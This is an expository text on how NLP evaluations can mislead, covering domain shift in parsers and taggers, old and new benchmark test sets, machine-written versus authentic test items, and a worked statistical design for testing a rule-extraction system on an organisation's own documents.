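A controlled test needs two versions of the same text, which evaluators seldom have. They usually run a cross-corpus test instead, in which they build a system on one collection of text, test it on another, and compare the result with the system's score on unseen text from the first collection. The BERT test on the iTrust documents had no score from the first collection for comparison.

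The drop in score on such a test measures domain shift, but it doesn't identify the cause. Newspaper articles and hotel reviews differ in topic, style, how much the text was edited before it was collected, and often the annotators' conventions. If a parser loses ten points between them, differences in how the text was prepared may account for most of the loss or none of it.

### From newspapers to tweets and reviews

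Most English parsers were trained on the same annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles. *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance* (Gildea, 2001) compared results on those articles and on the Brown corpus, whose annotated part is mostly fiction. *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) gives the F1 scores, which cover sentences of up to 40 words.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
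|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Newspaper | 86.4 |
| Newspaper | Brown | 80.6 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| Both | Brown | 84.3 |

The newspaper parser scored 5.8 points lower on Brown than on newspaper text. Training on Brown instead recovered 3.4 of those points. The other 2.4 remained even when the training and test text matched, so Brown may be harder to parse, or its training set, about half the size of the newspaper one, may have been too small. Someone who saw only the first two rows would blame the whole loss on the mismatch.

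A parser can also recover much of the loss without any annotated text of the new kind. McClosky and colleagues' parser initially scored 89.7% on newspaper text and 82.9% on Brown. They added a second stage that chose among the parser's 50 best analyses, then retrained the parser on 2.5 million more newspaper sentences that the two-stage system had analysed. The Brown score rose to 87.8%, close to the 88.4% of a system trained on Brown. Since the extra text also came from a newspaper, part of the original loss was probably due to too little training text of any kind.

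Tweets caused a much larger drop. In *#hardtoparse*, Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues (2011) ran MaltParser on 269 sentences from Twitter. MaltParser relies on a separate program, a tagger, to identify each word's part of speech. The researchers tested it first with the tagger's output and then with the correct parts of speech. The scores are the percentage of words that the parser gave the right link and label.

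| Word classes | Newspaper | Tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the tagger | 88.0 | 67.3 | 20.7 |
| Correct | 90.0 | 78.3 | 11.6 |

Giving the parser the correct word classes removed about nine points of the gap. The tagger's accuracy fell from 96.3% on newspaper text to 84.1% on tweets, and more than half of the words it got wrong were missing from its vocabulary. In "i heart beltran", it labelled "heart" a noun, which left the parser with no verb.

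Foster and colleagues edited even these tweets, splitting them into sentences by hand and replacing user names and links with the placeholders "Username" and "Urlname". The tagger mislabelled "Username" 19 times out of 43. This preparation may have lowered the score, although the tagger might have done no better with the real names.

In 2012, 11 institutions entered a parsing contest on the Google Web Treebank, a collection of annotated e-mails, blogs, newsgroup posts, reviews and answers from a question site. The teams could use annotated newspaper text and unannotated web text. Petrov and McDonald's *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* reports that the best systems scored 80 to 84% on the web text, while scores of about 90% were routine on newspapers. The question site, which had many questions and commands, was the hardest source.

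Ten years later, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Open-Domain Constituency Parsing*, tested five parsers trained on newspaper text on 25 test sets. They annotated five of the sets themselves, with 1,000 sentences in each. The table gives F1 scores for one of the parsers, the Berkeley neural parser, with and without BERT.

| Text | Words per sentence | Without BERT | With BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
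| Newspaper (home) | 23.5 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| Brown | 19.0 | 87.7 | 93.4 |
| Law | 25.6 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Web text | 15.2 | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Forum posts | 22.0 | 78.6 | 87.0 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 26.2 | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| Dialogue | 13.5 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| Literature | 23.2 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| Telephone calls | 9.4 | 76.1 | 84.5 |
| Product reviews | 13.3 | 76.2 | 84.3 |

On kinds of text they were not built for, the parsers with BERT scored between about 84% and 94%. BERT reduced this parser's drop from its newspaper score from 16.9 points to 11.4 on reviews, and from 9.0 to 3.7 on legal text. But the parser's shortfall from 100 on reviews was 3.4 times its shortfall on newspapers without BERT, and 3.7 times with it.

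### What makes the other text harder

Yang and colleagues found that scores followed differences in grammatical structure more closely than the share of unknown words. The parser did far better on the legal sentences than on the reviews, even though 7% of the words in each set were absent from the training text. Sentence length also explains little here, because the legal sentences were almost twice as long as those in the reviews.

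Web text contains many structures that are rare in newspaper articles, including questions, commands, fragments and long lists of names. Its capitalization is also unreliable. Some of the tweets had names in lower case, ordinary words in capitals, or headline-style capitals, as in "Obama Loses Two More Appointees". A tagger that relies on capitals to find names can mislabel words in all of these cases.

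Removing lists from a test set can take out easy items for some parsers and the hardest ones for another. Plank set aside three Dutch cycling articles that were mostly lists of race winners, in "sentences" averaging six words. Two of the three parsers scored very well on them, but the third got its lowest scores there.

Kanayama and colleagues tested whether two of these differences matter by changing the training text. They removed the final punctuation from some training sentences. They also cut noun phrases such as "a city with a lake" out of full sentences and added them as separate items. Then they retrained the Stanza parser in four languages and evaluated it on the standard parsing test, 500 customer reviews, and 1,500 Wikipedia section titles per language.

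With as many added phrases as the method allowed, the parser recognised 95.3% of English titles as noun phrases, up from 91.6%, which removed more than 40% of the errors. Its score on the standard English test rose only from 83.8% to 84.0%. Anyone who looked only at that test would have missed the improvement, because it contains too few such phrases or gives them too little weight.

Removing final punctuation from a fifth of the training sentences stopped the parser from labelling the last word of a title as a punctuation mark. How common this error had been is unclear, because the paper's text gives the original rate in German, French and Spanish as 3 to 4%, but a table caption labels the same figures as counts, which would mean three or four titles in 1,500. Removing it from every training sentence lowered the standard score by almost three points in German and French.

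The effect on a practical task was small. A program used the parses to detect whether a review was positive or negative, and the measure was recall:

| Language | Original training text | Best altered version |
|---|---|---|
| German | 52.1% | 54.6% |
| French | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Spanish | 37.5% | 38.4% |
| English | 48.9% | 49.6% |

The last column shows the best of 11 versions, each trained only once, so luck probably accounts for part of the gains. The English gain is within the variation between repeated runs of the original. This is unsurprising because the English training collection already had more fragments than the reviews. Making training text messier helps only if the documents the system is used on are messy in the same way.

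### New test sets for old benchmarks

A low score on new text can also result from adaptive overfitting, which happens when researchers use one test set for years and keep the designs that do well on it. Some of those designs may suit only that test set's peculiarities. A fresh test set from the original source can detect this, because the items are new but the kind of text is the same.

SQuAD is a benchmark in which systems answer questions about Wikipedia passages. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) introduced four new test sets for it, one from Wikipedia and three from other sources. Results on the new Wikipedia set gave no evidence of adaptive overfitting, despite several years of heavy use of the original test set. On the other three, average F1 fell by 3.8 points for *New York Times* articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews.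 Given the Wikipedia result, overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the large drops. The drop was by far the smallest for the *New York Times* articles, the only professionally edited text of the three, although they also differ from the others in topic and style.

In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) retested programs that find the names of people, places and organisations. The standard test for this task, from 2003, uses Reuters articles from December 1996. To make a new test set, Liu and Ritter annotated Reuters articles from December 2020, using the same tokeniser and almost the same number of tokens. They then ran more than 20 models trained on the old data on the new test set.

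| Model | F1 on 1996 news | F1 on 2020 news |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 72.6 |
| Pooled Flair | 93.2 | 88.8 |
| BERT (large) | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 |

The older designs lost up to 18 points, while several newer ones lost nothing. Liu and Ritter checked for overfitting in two ways. They first plotted each model's new score against its old one and fitted a line. If the gains on the old test had come from its peculiarities, each point gained there should correspond to less than a point on the new articles. It corresponded to about 2.7 points. This doesn't rule out overfitting that affected every model equally, so they also divided the 2003 data into new training and test portions. Nearly all the models did slightly better on the new test portion than on the original test. They tried only one such division, though, and its test portion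 may have been easy.

The age of the text was a better explanation. Liu and Ritter retrained one model's word representations, called ELMo, on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of older news. The model's score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1% to 90.8%, while its score on the 1996 articles hardly changed, so the gap between the two shrank from 5.3 points to 1.3.

The 2020 articles were newer than any text the tested models had been trained on. Current language models may well have been trained on the articles or the published answers, so a good score on this set today would be weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar news.

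Pre-trained models had narrowed the performance gaps between kinds of text by 2022, but these studies predate current models. The 2026 results for the two iTrust versions show that a gap can persist with language models, though they cover only one document and one task.

### Whether a better benchmark score carries over

Systems that do better on the kind of text they were built for usually do better on other kinds too, as Petrov and McDonald found in the 2012 contest. The second stage that McClosky and colleagues added had over a million features tuned to newspaper text, and it still raised the score on the Brown corpus by 2.3 points. In Liu and Ritter's plot, gains on the old benchmark came with larger gains on recent news.

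The ranking of individual systems is much less dependable. The team that won the dependency-parsing part of the 2012 contest ranked only seventh on newspaper text. Among the name finders, Pooled Flair beat RoBERTa by 0.4 points on the 1996 articles but trailed it by 4.5 on the 2020 ones. Two of the parsers that Yang and colleagues tested without BERT both scored about 91.5% on newspapers but differed by six points on literature. A lead of a point or so on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence of which system will do better on another kind of text.

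Label errors in the benchmark make small leads even less informative. In *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik corrected 7.0% of the labels in the English name-finding data from 2003. By then, the best models scored close to or above the estimated limit set by such errors.

One result from Yang and colleagues may reflect a biased answer key. When both used BERT, the Berkeley parser and the in-order parser scored within 0.3 points of each other on newspapers, the Brown corpus, web text, biomedical abstracts and telephone calls. On all five newly annotated sets, the Berkeley parser led by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Annotators made the answer keys for those sets by correcting the output of a parser based on the Berkeley parser. Anchoring, as in the experiment by Berzak and colleagues, could produce this lead and would also make the scores on the new sets too high. The Berkeley parser may still be better on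 these kinds of text, and only answer keys made from scratch could settle the question.

Ungrammatical text can also change how parsers rank. Hashemi and Hwa (2016), in *An Evaluation of Parser Robustness for Ungrammatical Sentences*, tested parsers on 10,000 faulty sentences by learners of English and 10,000 from machine translation. They compared each parser's output for a faulty sentence with its output for the corrected one, ignoring links to words that appeared in only one version. A parser therefore lost nothing for making the same mistake in both versions. Of seven parsers trained on newspaper text, Yara ranked second on newspaper text but last on machine translation, where scores ranged from 73.2 to 77.8. On the learners' sentences, all seven scored within a point of each other.

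### Annotation differences that look like a domain gap

A parser can also lose points because the new collection's annotators followed different rules. *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing* (Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) reports that a parser's accuracy fell from 90% on newspaper text to 84% on biomedical text. Much of the loss involved nouns. In the newspaper collection, all the other words in "the New York State Insurance Department" attach to the last word, "Department". In the biomedical collection, the main word of "the detoxification enzyme glutathione transferase P1-1" is "enzyme". The parser attached the other words to "P1-1", in line with the newspaper rules, and this was scored as an error.

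To see how much these links mattered, Dredze and colleagues gave a simpler version of the parser the correct links between nouns. Its accuracy on the biomedical text rose from 78% to 87%. But the correct links also fixed genuine mistakes on difficult nouns, so the different rules account for only part of the nine-point gain. The researchers' argument that the rules were the main cause rests more on examples like the enzyme.

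Conversion between annotation formats can have the same effect. The organisers of the 2012 contest used a program to convert phrase structures into links between words. It worked well on newspaper text but often mislabelled lists in web text that had no "and" before the last item. Parsers trained on links from newspaper text lost points for labelling such lists correctly. Parsers that produced phrase structures had an advantage because their output went through the same program and picked up the same errors as the answer key. Petrov and McDonald call this a "spurious domain shift".

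Mukherjee and Kübler point out in *Domain Adaptation in Dependency Parsing via Transformation Based Error Driven Learning* that annotations can differ between collections even when they follow the same written guidelines. A direct check is to have the new annotators label some of the old text. Liu and Ritter mixed articles from the 1996 test in with the new ones, and the new labels for those articles matched the originals with an F1 of 95.5%. A difference in labelling style is therefore very unlikely to explain an 18-point drop, but it could matter for a drop of one or two points.

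Yang and colleagues applied a similar check before and during annotation. Their annotators practised on 100 newspaper sentences until they were accurate enough. The researchers then re-annotated a tenth of each batch and rejected the batch if agreement fell below 95%. When the new annotations already exist, an evaluator can sort the errors by type and read a sample. If the system repeatedly gives the same answer for one construction, and that answer is correct under the old rules, the problem is probably in the comparison rather than the system.

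## Test items written for a benchmark and inputs taken from use

People wrote the newspaper articles, tweets and reviews in the cross-corpus tests for their own purposes. In other benchmarks, annotators or a language model wrote the items for the test, often starting from the answer.

A writer who needs a test sentence for the rule "nurse, edit, chart" would probably write "Nurses can edit charts." A hospital's own document might read, "Ward staff may amend the notes until the patient is discharged." To extract the rule from that sentence, a system has to work out that nurses are ward staff and that the notes are the chart. The writer's sentence is easier because it uses the words of the expected answer. It also lacks the time limit, because the three-part format has no place for one.

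### Code4Policy's test sentences

Code4Policy, the extractor that reached 99% F1 on machine-written policies, comes from a 2024 conference paper by Lawal, Rios and colleagues, *Translating Natural Language Specifications into Access Control Policies*. They tested it on 917 sentences about a bank, a health service and a university. (Habib and colleagues put the number at about 250.)

An OpenAI model wrote the sentences in steps. For the university, the researchers told it to act as a security administrator and create a tree of job positions. It then listed the resources that each position could and could not access, and turned each entry into a sentence, such as "Students (All Colleges) cannot access other students' academic records." The subject, the resource and the choice between "permit" and "deny" therefore existed before the sentence did. A person checked the output at each step to keep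 faulty data out of the test.

Each sentence also seems to contain only one rule, since in all three sets the permissions, prohibitions and obligations add up to exactly the number of sentences. By contrast, Slankas and colleagues counted 2.6 and 4.1 rules per access-control sentence in the two iTrust versions.

Code4Policy asks a language model to fill in a template written as Python code. With the template alone, its F1 was zero on all three rule types tested. After Lawal and colleagues added worked examples, F1 rose to between 0.98 and 1.00. They suggest that this near-perfect result probably arose because a language model wrote the test sentences. They did not test the fourth rule type, assignments, because the job tree already contained them.

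### Why the retests scored lower

Habib and colleagues rebuilt Code4Policy for both of their 2026 studies and ran it on the four sets of requirements sentences. In the second study, they scored its output in several ways. The second and fourth figures below are averages over the four documents, calculated from the published results.

| Scoring rule | Share of 714 sentences |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.5% |
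| Exact match with verbs grouped into five kinds | 14% |
| Correct with no problem at all | 51.7% |
| Right rule type | 72% |
| Faithful to the source sentence | 83.9% |

When verbs were grouped, exact match ranged from 3.7% on CyberChair to 18.7% on the IBM document. Grouping matters because the template replaces every verb with a code for reading, writing, creating, deleting or executing, so its output can rarely match an answer key that uses "submit" or "provide". Most of the apparent drop from 99% therefore comes from the scoring rule, and the drop is about 15 points when the output is judged by meaning.

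The template accounts for part of that drop because its published form cannot express obligations or assignments, which make up 194 of the 714 sentences. The published percentages imply that Code4Policy chose the right rule type for 515 of the other 520 (99%), but a program that always answered "permission" would have been right on 497 of them.

The template's limits did less harm to faithfulness. Only 115 outputs contained errors, so at least 79 of the 194 sentences outside the template's scope still got a faithful output. Some sentences can reasonably be read as either an assignment or a permission, and the template can express the permission.

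Even on the rule types that the template covers, Habib and colleagues measured an exact-match F1 of only 0.06 to 0.31 in the first study, depending on the document. They attribute these low scores to failed extraction, because ignoring plurals and possessives in the names raised Code4Policy's overall F1 by only a few points. But a system can name a resource differently in many other ways, and they didn't publish faithfulness by rule type. If all 115 errors in the second study fell on the 520 covered sentences, 78% of those outputs would still be faithful, and if none did, all would be. The loss on covered rule types is therefore at most about 21 points and could be zero.

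The retests also used different language models from the original, DeepSeek-Chat in the first and Qwen3.8-27B in the second. Nobody has published a run of either model on the 917 machine-written sentences, which are not publicly archived, so the effect of the text can't be separated from the effect of the model. Habib and colleagues argue, plausibly, that such a run would reproduce the 99% almost by construction, but the comparison still lacks it as a control.

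The rebuilt version may differ from the original in other ways. Habib and colleagues say they took the template and the worked examples from two code listings in the 2024 paper, but Lawal and colleagues say those listings contain no examples. The original scored zero without examples, so the choice of examples could matter a great deal. Lawal and colleagues also report near-perfect scores on 100 obligations, so their full version must have had some way to record obligations.

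### Questions written from a passage

Question-answering datasets show the same contrast between items written for a benchmark and items taken from use. *Defining Page-Centric Visual Document Retrieval and Evaluating Existing Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zuo and Sun, 2026) compares SQuAD 2.0 with Natural Questions. People wrote the SQuAD questions with the passage in front of them, whereas Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, which people typed before they knew the answer. Both datasets pair questions with passages and answers, but the questions differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and specificity.

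Someone writing a test question after reading "The bridge was completed in 1932" might write, "In what year was the bridge completed?" Someone searching for information might type "how old is the bridge". A program can answer the first question by finding the sentence with the same words and copying the date. The second question shares only "the bridge" with that sentence, and answering it requires subtracting 1932 from the current year.

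Most benchmarks for finding pages in PDFs, scans and slide decks use SQuAD-style questions. In 41 of the 42 that Zhang, Zuo and Sun examined, a person or a language model wrote the queries after seeing material from the collection, and the other reuses Google searches. Writing from the source also guarantees that every question has an answer in the collection, so these benchmarks can't be used to test what a system does when there is none. One benchmark also excludes any query that more than one page could answer, which makes scoring easier but removes the vague requests that real users often make.

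Some benchmark builders try to reduce the bias. For two versions of the ViDoRe benchmark, the query writers saw only summaries and descriptions of the documents, so they could not copy the wording of a page, although a summary can still include some of the page's terms.

### Generated questions and students' questions

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested how much the source of the questions matters for a chatbot at a mathematics faculty in Warsaw. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer from the faculty's web pages and PDFs. For one test set, Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from these documents. For the other, 89 students listed questions about their studies that they had recently needed answered, and 322 questions remained after duplicates were removed.

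One generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote questions like "Session end date?" and "Timetable?" The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions.

Only 165 of the students' questions could be matched to a fixed page. The other 157 needed live or personal information or were too vague. The table gives Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right document was among the first five results.

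| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Change | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, dense | 0.820 | 0.527 | −0.293 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, dense | 0.849 | 0.545 | −0.304 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 0.896 | 0.527 | −0.369 | 2.70 |

The difference in the number of questions doesn't explain the drop. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the hybrid method never scored below 0.824. The drop also remained after they adjusted for the mix of topics.

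Hybrid search led on the generated questions but not on the students' questions, probably because it relies partly on shared words. Dense search turns the question and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the lists. Hybrid search adds BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with the question. A long question generated from a page gives BM25 many words to match, but "Timetable?" gives it only one. Adding BM25 to dense search in the same database raised Hit@5 by 4.7 points on the generated questions. On the students' questions, it brought no gain and made each search more than a second slower.

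The evidence for this lost lead is weaker than the evidence for the overall drop. The difference between 0.545 and 0.527 on the students' questions is only three questions. All five accuracy measures published for the hybrid method on those questions also match ChromaDB's to three decimals. That would be a surprising coincidence for two such different methods, so one row of the table may be a copying error.

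The students also asked about fewer documents. The academic calendar was the right source for a quarter of their answerable questions. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 0.545, as high as the best search method, though it would need to know in advance which pages those were. The same approach would have scored 0.233 on the generated questions.

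### Splitting real sentences instead of simple ones

In the split-and-rephrase task, a system rewrites a complex sentence as several shorter ones without changing the meaning. The usual test set, WebSplit, was built automatically by matching sentences through formal records of their meaning. *Small but Mighty* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) sampled 100 of its complex sentences and found that three grammatical patterns covered all of them. One pattern was a clause beginning with a word such as "which", and another was two statements joined by "and".

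They wrote a program with one rule for each pattern and compared it with the leading neural model of the time. They then collected new test sentences from Wikipedia and from contracts, and paid people to rewrite them. Other workers judged each rewrite on six criteria, including whether it lost a fact or left a sentence that should have been split further.

| Test sentences | Average length in tokens | Neural model correct | Three-rule program correct | Human rewrites correct |
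|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSplit | 20.6 | 50.1% | 51.7% | – |
| Wikipedia | 29.6 | 37.3% | 28.5% | 68.4% |
| Contracts | 41.5 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 63.3% |

The two systems were nearly tied on WebSplit, but the neural model led by almost nine points on Wikipedia and trailed by about eight on contracts. These systems are much older than current language models, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the test sets.

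The automatic measure BLEU, which scores an output by the short word sequences it shares with reference answers, would have given the wrong impression. The neural model's BLEU score rose from 62.6 on WebSplit to 87.0 on Wikipedia, while its share of correct rewrites fell by 13 percentage points. An output that copies most of a long sentence unchanged can share many word sequences with a good rewrite even if it doesn't split the sentence properly.

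Even the new sentences are tidier than the documents they came from. The researchers kept only sentences made up of letters, digits, spaces, commas and full stops, and checked that each was well formed. This filter would exclude the bonus clause that cites "Sec. 4.3(c)" because it contains brackets. The rewriters could also reject a sentence as too simple or too problematic to split. The contract scores may therefore still overstate performance on contracts as lawyers write them.

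### A test on office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes an earlier round, in which the tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, scoring 65% on average. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. For example, benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. At Epoch, the models also had to gather context and use tools.

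The result has limited relevance to document processing. A model can read every source correctly and still plan a poor research project, so a model that misses Epoch's standard may still be good at extracting rules or finding pages. The result does show that a model can lead a benchmark index without meeting a particular employer's expectations. Someone choosing a model for document work would need to test it on documents.

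### Where composed items are useful

Test items written for a benchmark can stand in for real text that can't be published. Lawal and colleagues generated their sentences partly because organisations keep their access-control policies private and the few public datasets often need substantial additions.

Written test items can also cover rare cases. Only 23 of the 725 access-control sentences in the four requirements documents are prohibitions, compared with 284 of the 917 that the language model wrote. If a system handled all 23 correctly, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on prohibitions would be about 86%. If it handled all 284 correctly, the lower end would be about 99%, but that estimate would apply only to prohibitions worded like the generated ones.

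Written test items also have known answers, which is especially useful for testing a program that looks for errors. An evaluator who inserts the errors knows exactly what the program should find. However, inserted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Text2NGAC's structural checks caught 99.7% of 918 errors of kinds that the researchers had designed to trigger those checks, but only 72.6% of 420 errors modelled on mistakes the system had actually made.

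NGAC-IR's check for errors of meaning showed a similar problem. Its language-model judge caught 94.6% of 650 inserted errors. On the system's real output, the judge and a few fixed rules together caught 26 of 31 errors, or 84%. The most common real error, with 18 of the 31 cases, was recording a permission or duty only as a statement of what belongs to what. None of the inserted errors were of this kind. The judge cannot detect it because the record contains no permission or duty to examine, but the fixed rules caught most of these cases.

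Composed items are also cheap. Kucia and Gawlik could generate almost any number of questions for very little money, while the number of authentic ones depended on how many students replied. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues paid workers about $1,600 to rewrite 1,000 real sentences and check the results. Generated questions can also cover parts of a collection that a small sample of users misses. In Warsaw, the generated questions drew on 165 documents and the students' questions on 53, so the generated ones could reveal a failure on a page that no student had asked about.

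### Limits of authentic inputs

Small samples make scores on authentic questions imprecise. With 165 questions, a Hit@5 of 0.545 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.62. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because many students contributed more than one question, and questions from the same student may resemble each other.

The right answers are also less certain for real inputs than for composed items. Someone has to decide which page a student who typed "Timetable?" wanted. In the Warsaw study, one of two annotators made this decision for each question, and they discussed only the questions that involved more than one administrative process. Both had helped select the documents that the chatbot searches, so they knew the pages well, but they may have recognised the intended page more readily than an outsider would.

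Leaving out questions without a clear answer makes the test selective again. Students asked most often about class schedules, but only 47% of those questions could be matched to a fixed page, so the Hit@5 scores exclude the other 53%.

Finally, authentic inputs represent only the people who supplied them. The 89 respondents all studied at one faculty, and hospital staff or even students elsewhere would ask about different things and word their questions differently. People may also write more briefly in a survey than when they need an answer. Usage logs would avoid that problem, but they exist only once a system is running, and they leave out anyone who has stopped using it.

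## Designing a test on one's own documents

An organisation usually has its documents before it buys a system to process them, so it can test the system on real inputs in advance. Suppose a hospital group has 400 policy manuals and wants a system that extracts the access-control rules in them. (The hospital group and its figures are invented.)

### Drawing the sample

The evaluator first defines which documents the system will have to process, in this case all manuals in force, including scans of signed copies but not old drafts. The evaluator then numbers the files and draws 20 at random before opening any of them. The test includes each selected manual in full, because picking sentences by hand would again favor tidy ones and omit the headings, lists and tables around them.

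A random sample can miss rare kinds of file. If 5% of the manuals are scans, a sample of 20 will contain no scan about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To avoid this, the evaluator can sample scans and other files separately and weight each group's result by its share of the 400 manuals. In this example, one of the 20 sampled manuals is a scan, which matches the 5% share.

Next, the evaluator saves untouched copies of the files, with a checksum for each (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file), and records the system's version and settings. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends keeping full logs of inputs and outputs, because evaluators can't detect a bug from an average score alone.

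### Annotating the manuals

The 20 manuals contain 900 sentences. Working separately, two people who know the hospital's rules mark the sentences that state an access rule and write down each rule. They read the original pages and don't see the system's output, since correcting that output would anchor them to it. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which tested a system that extracted measured properties of materials from scientific papers, also used an answer key made by hand, independently of the system. About half of the extracted values differed from the key in at least one field.

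The annotators' agreement should be measured before they discuss their labels. Suppose two annotators mark whether each sentence contains a rule, and they agree on 92% of sentences. If each finds a rule in a third of the sentences, they would agree on about 56% by chance (⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × ⅔). Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.92 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.82.

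Afterwards they settle their disagreements, and where a sentence has two legitimate readings, they record both in the key. They end up with 300 access-control sentences. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each manual has 15.

### Running both versions

For the raw run, the system processes the original files itself, from page conversion to the final rules. The evaluator matches its output to the 300 sentences by character position, as Dridan and Oepen did for parsers. For the prepared run, a third person types out the 300 sentences and cleans them as a benchmark builder might, by removing codes, replacing slashes and splitting long sentences. Since both runs cover the same sentences, the difference between their scores measures how much of the gap comes from editing.

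Both runs use the same answer key, which is based on the original sentences. If cleaning deleted the exception for billing notes, a rule without that exception is wrong in both runs. A sentence that the editor split into three still counts as one, and it is right only if all its rules are right. The people marking the output shouldn't know which run it came from.

If the system produces no usable output for a sentence, that sentence counts as an error. Leaving such sentences out can change which system looks better. Habib and colleagues ran NGAC-IR with and without a grammar that forces the model's output into the required format. Without the grammar, 32 of the 714 outputs were unusable. With those counted as errors, exact match was 44.1% without the grammar and 44.5% with it. If the researchers had left out the 32, the version without the grammar would have scored about 46% and looked better.

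### The paired comparison

These are the results for the 300 sentences:

| | Right on raw files | Wrong on raw files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on prepared text | 210 | 45 | 255 |
| Wrong on prepared text | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 222 | 78 | 300 |

Accuracy is 85% on prepared text and 74% on raw files. Only the sentences whose result changed affect the difference. Let b be the number right only when prepared (45), c the number right only when raw (12) and n the number of sentences (300):

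- Difference: (b − c) / n = 33 / 300 = 11 points
- Standard error: √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(57 − 3.63) / 300 = 2.4 points
- 95% interval: 11 ± 1.96 × 2.4, or about 6 to 16 points

This formula is for items scored right or wrong. Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general version that also works for scores such as F1. If the two scores had come from different samples of 300 sentences each, the interval would have been wider, at about 5 to 17 points.

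McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether chance could explain the difference. Its statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), here 33² / 57, or 19.1. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In an exact version of the test, which uses the same coin-toss calculation as the controlled tests, the probability of a split at least this uneven is about one in 76,000. The exact version is safer when few results change, and the free software described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to it below 25 changes.

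The 12 sentences on which the system did worse after cleaning are worth checking, because the editor may have removed something the system relied on. Some of the declines may also be random variation, which the evaluator can measure by running the raw files twice and comparing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test. When Habib and colleagues ran NGAC-IR three times on the Text2Policy version of iTrust, the number of exact matches varied by at most two out of 234.

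### Resampling by document

The interval of 6 to 16 points assumes that the 300 sentences are independent, which they aren't. Sentences from one manual share an author, a layout and a file format, so the system tends to fail on many of them for the same reason. In this example, the converter can't read the scan at all:

| Manuals | Net sentences gained by preparation, per manual |
|---|---|
| 1 (the scan) | 12 |
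| 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 |

More than a third of the net gain of 33 sentences comes from one file. Another sample of 20 manuals might have included two such files or none.

The usual remedy is to resample whole documents. A program draws at random from the 20 manuals 20 times, putting each manual back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws a manual, it includes all the manual's sentences, with both results for each. It then calculates the difference in accuracy. The program repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the differences, which here is about 5 to 20 points.

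Miller also gives a formula for this adjustment, which raises the standard error here from 2.4 to 3.9 points and gives an interval of about 3 to 19. The two methods give slightly different results because one manual is so unusual, and both are rough with only 20 manuals. A third option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much sentences from the same document resemble each other. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a model assumes the same degree of resemblance in every group. The scan clearly breaks that assumption.

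Allowing for the grouping can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with this adjustment and 0.44 without it. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

The wider interval is the right one for a hospital group that wants to know about all 400 manuals. *New Report* (NIST, 2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population they represent. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the set.

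For the same reason, adding manuals helps more than adding sentences from the manuals already chosen. If 19% of results change, as they do here, the hospital would need about 590 independent sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. With manuals that vary as much as these, it would need about 1,500 sentences, or 100 manuals.

### Finding where the loss occurs

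The 11 points don't reveal which step to fix. To find out, the evaluator can replace one step's output with the correct result, leave the other steps alone and run the system again. Suppose the hospital does this for page conversion and sentence segmentation:

| Correct results supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Page text | 79% |
| Sentence boundaries | 75% |
| Both | 83% |

(The remaining two points, up to 85%, come from the edits to wording.)

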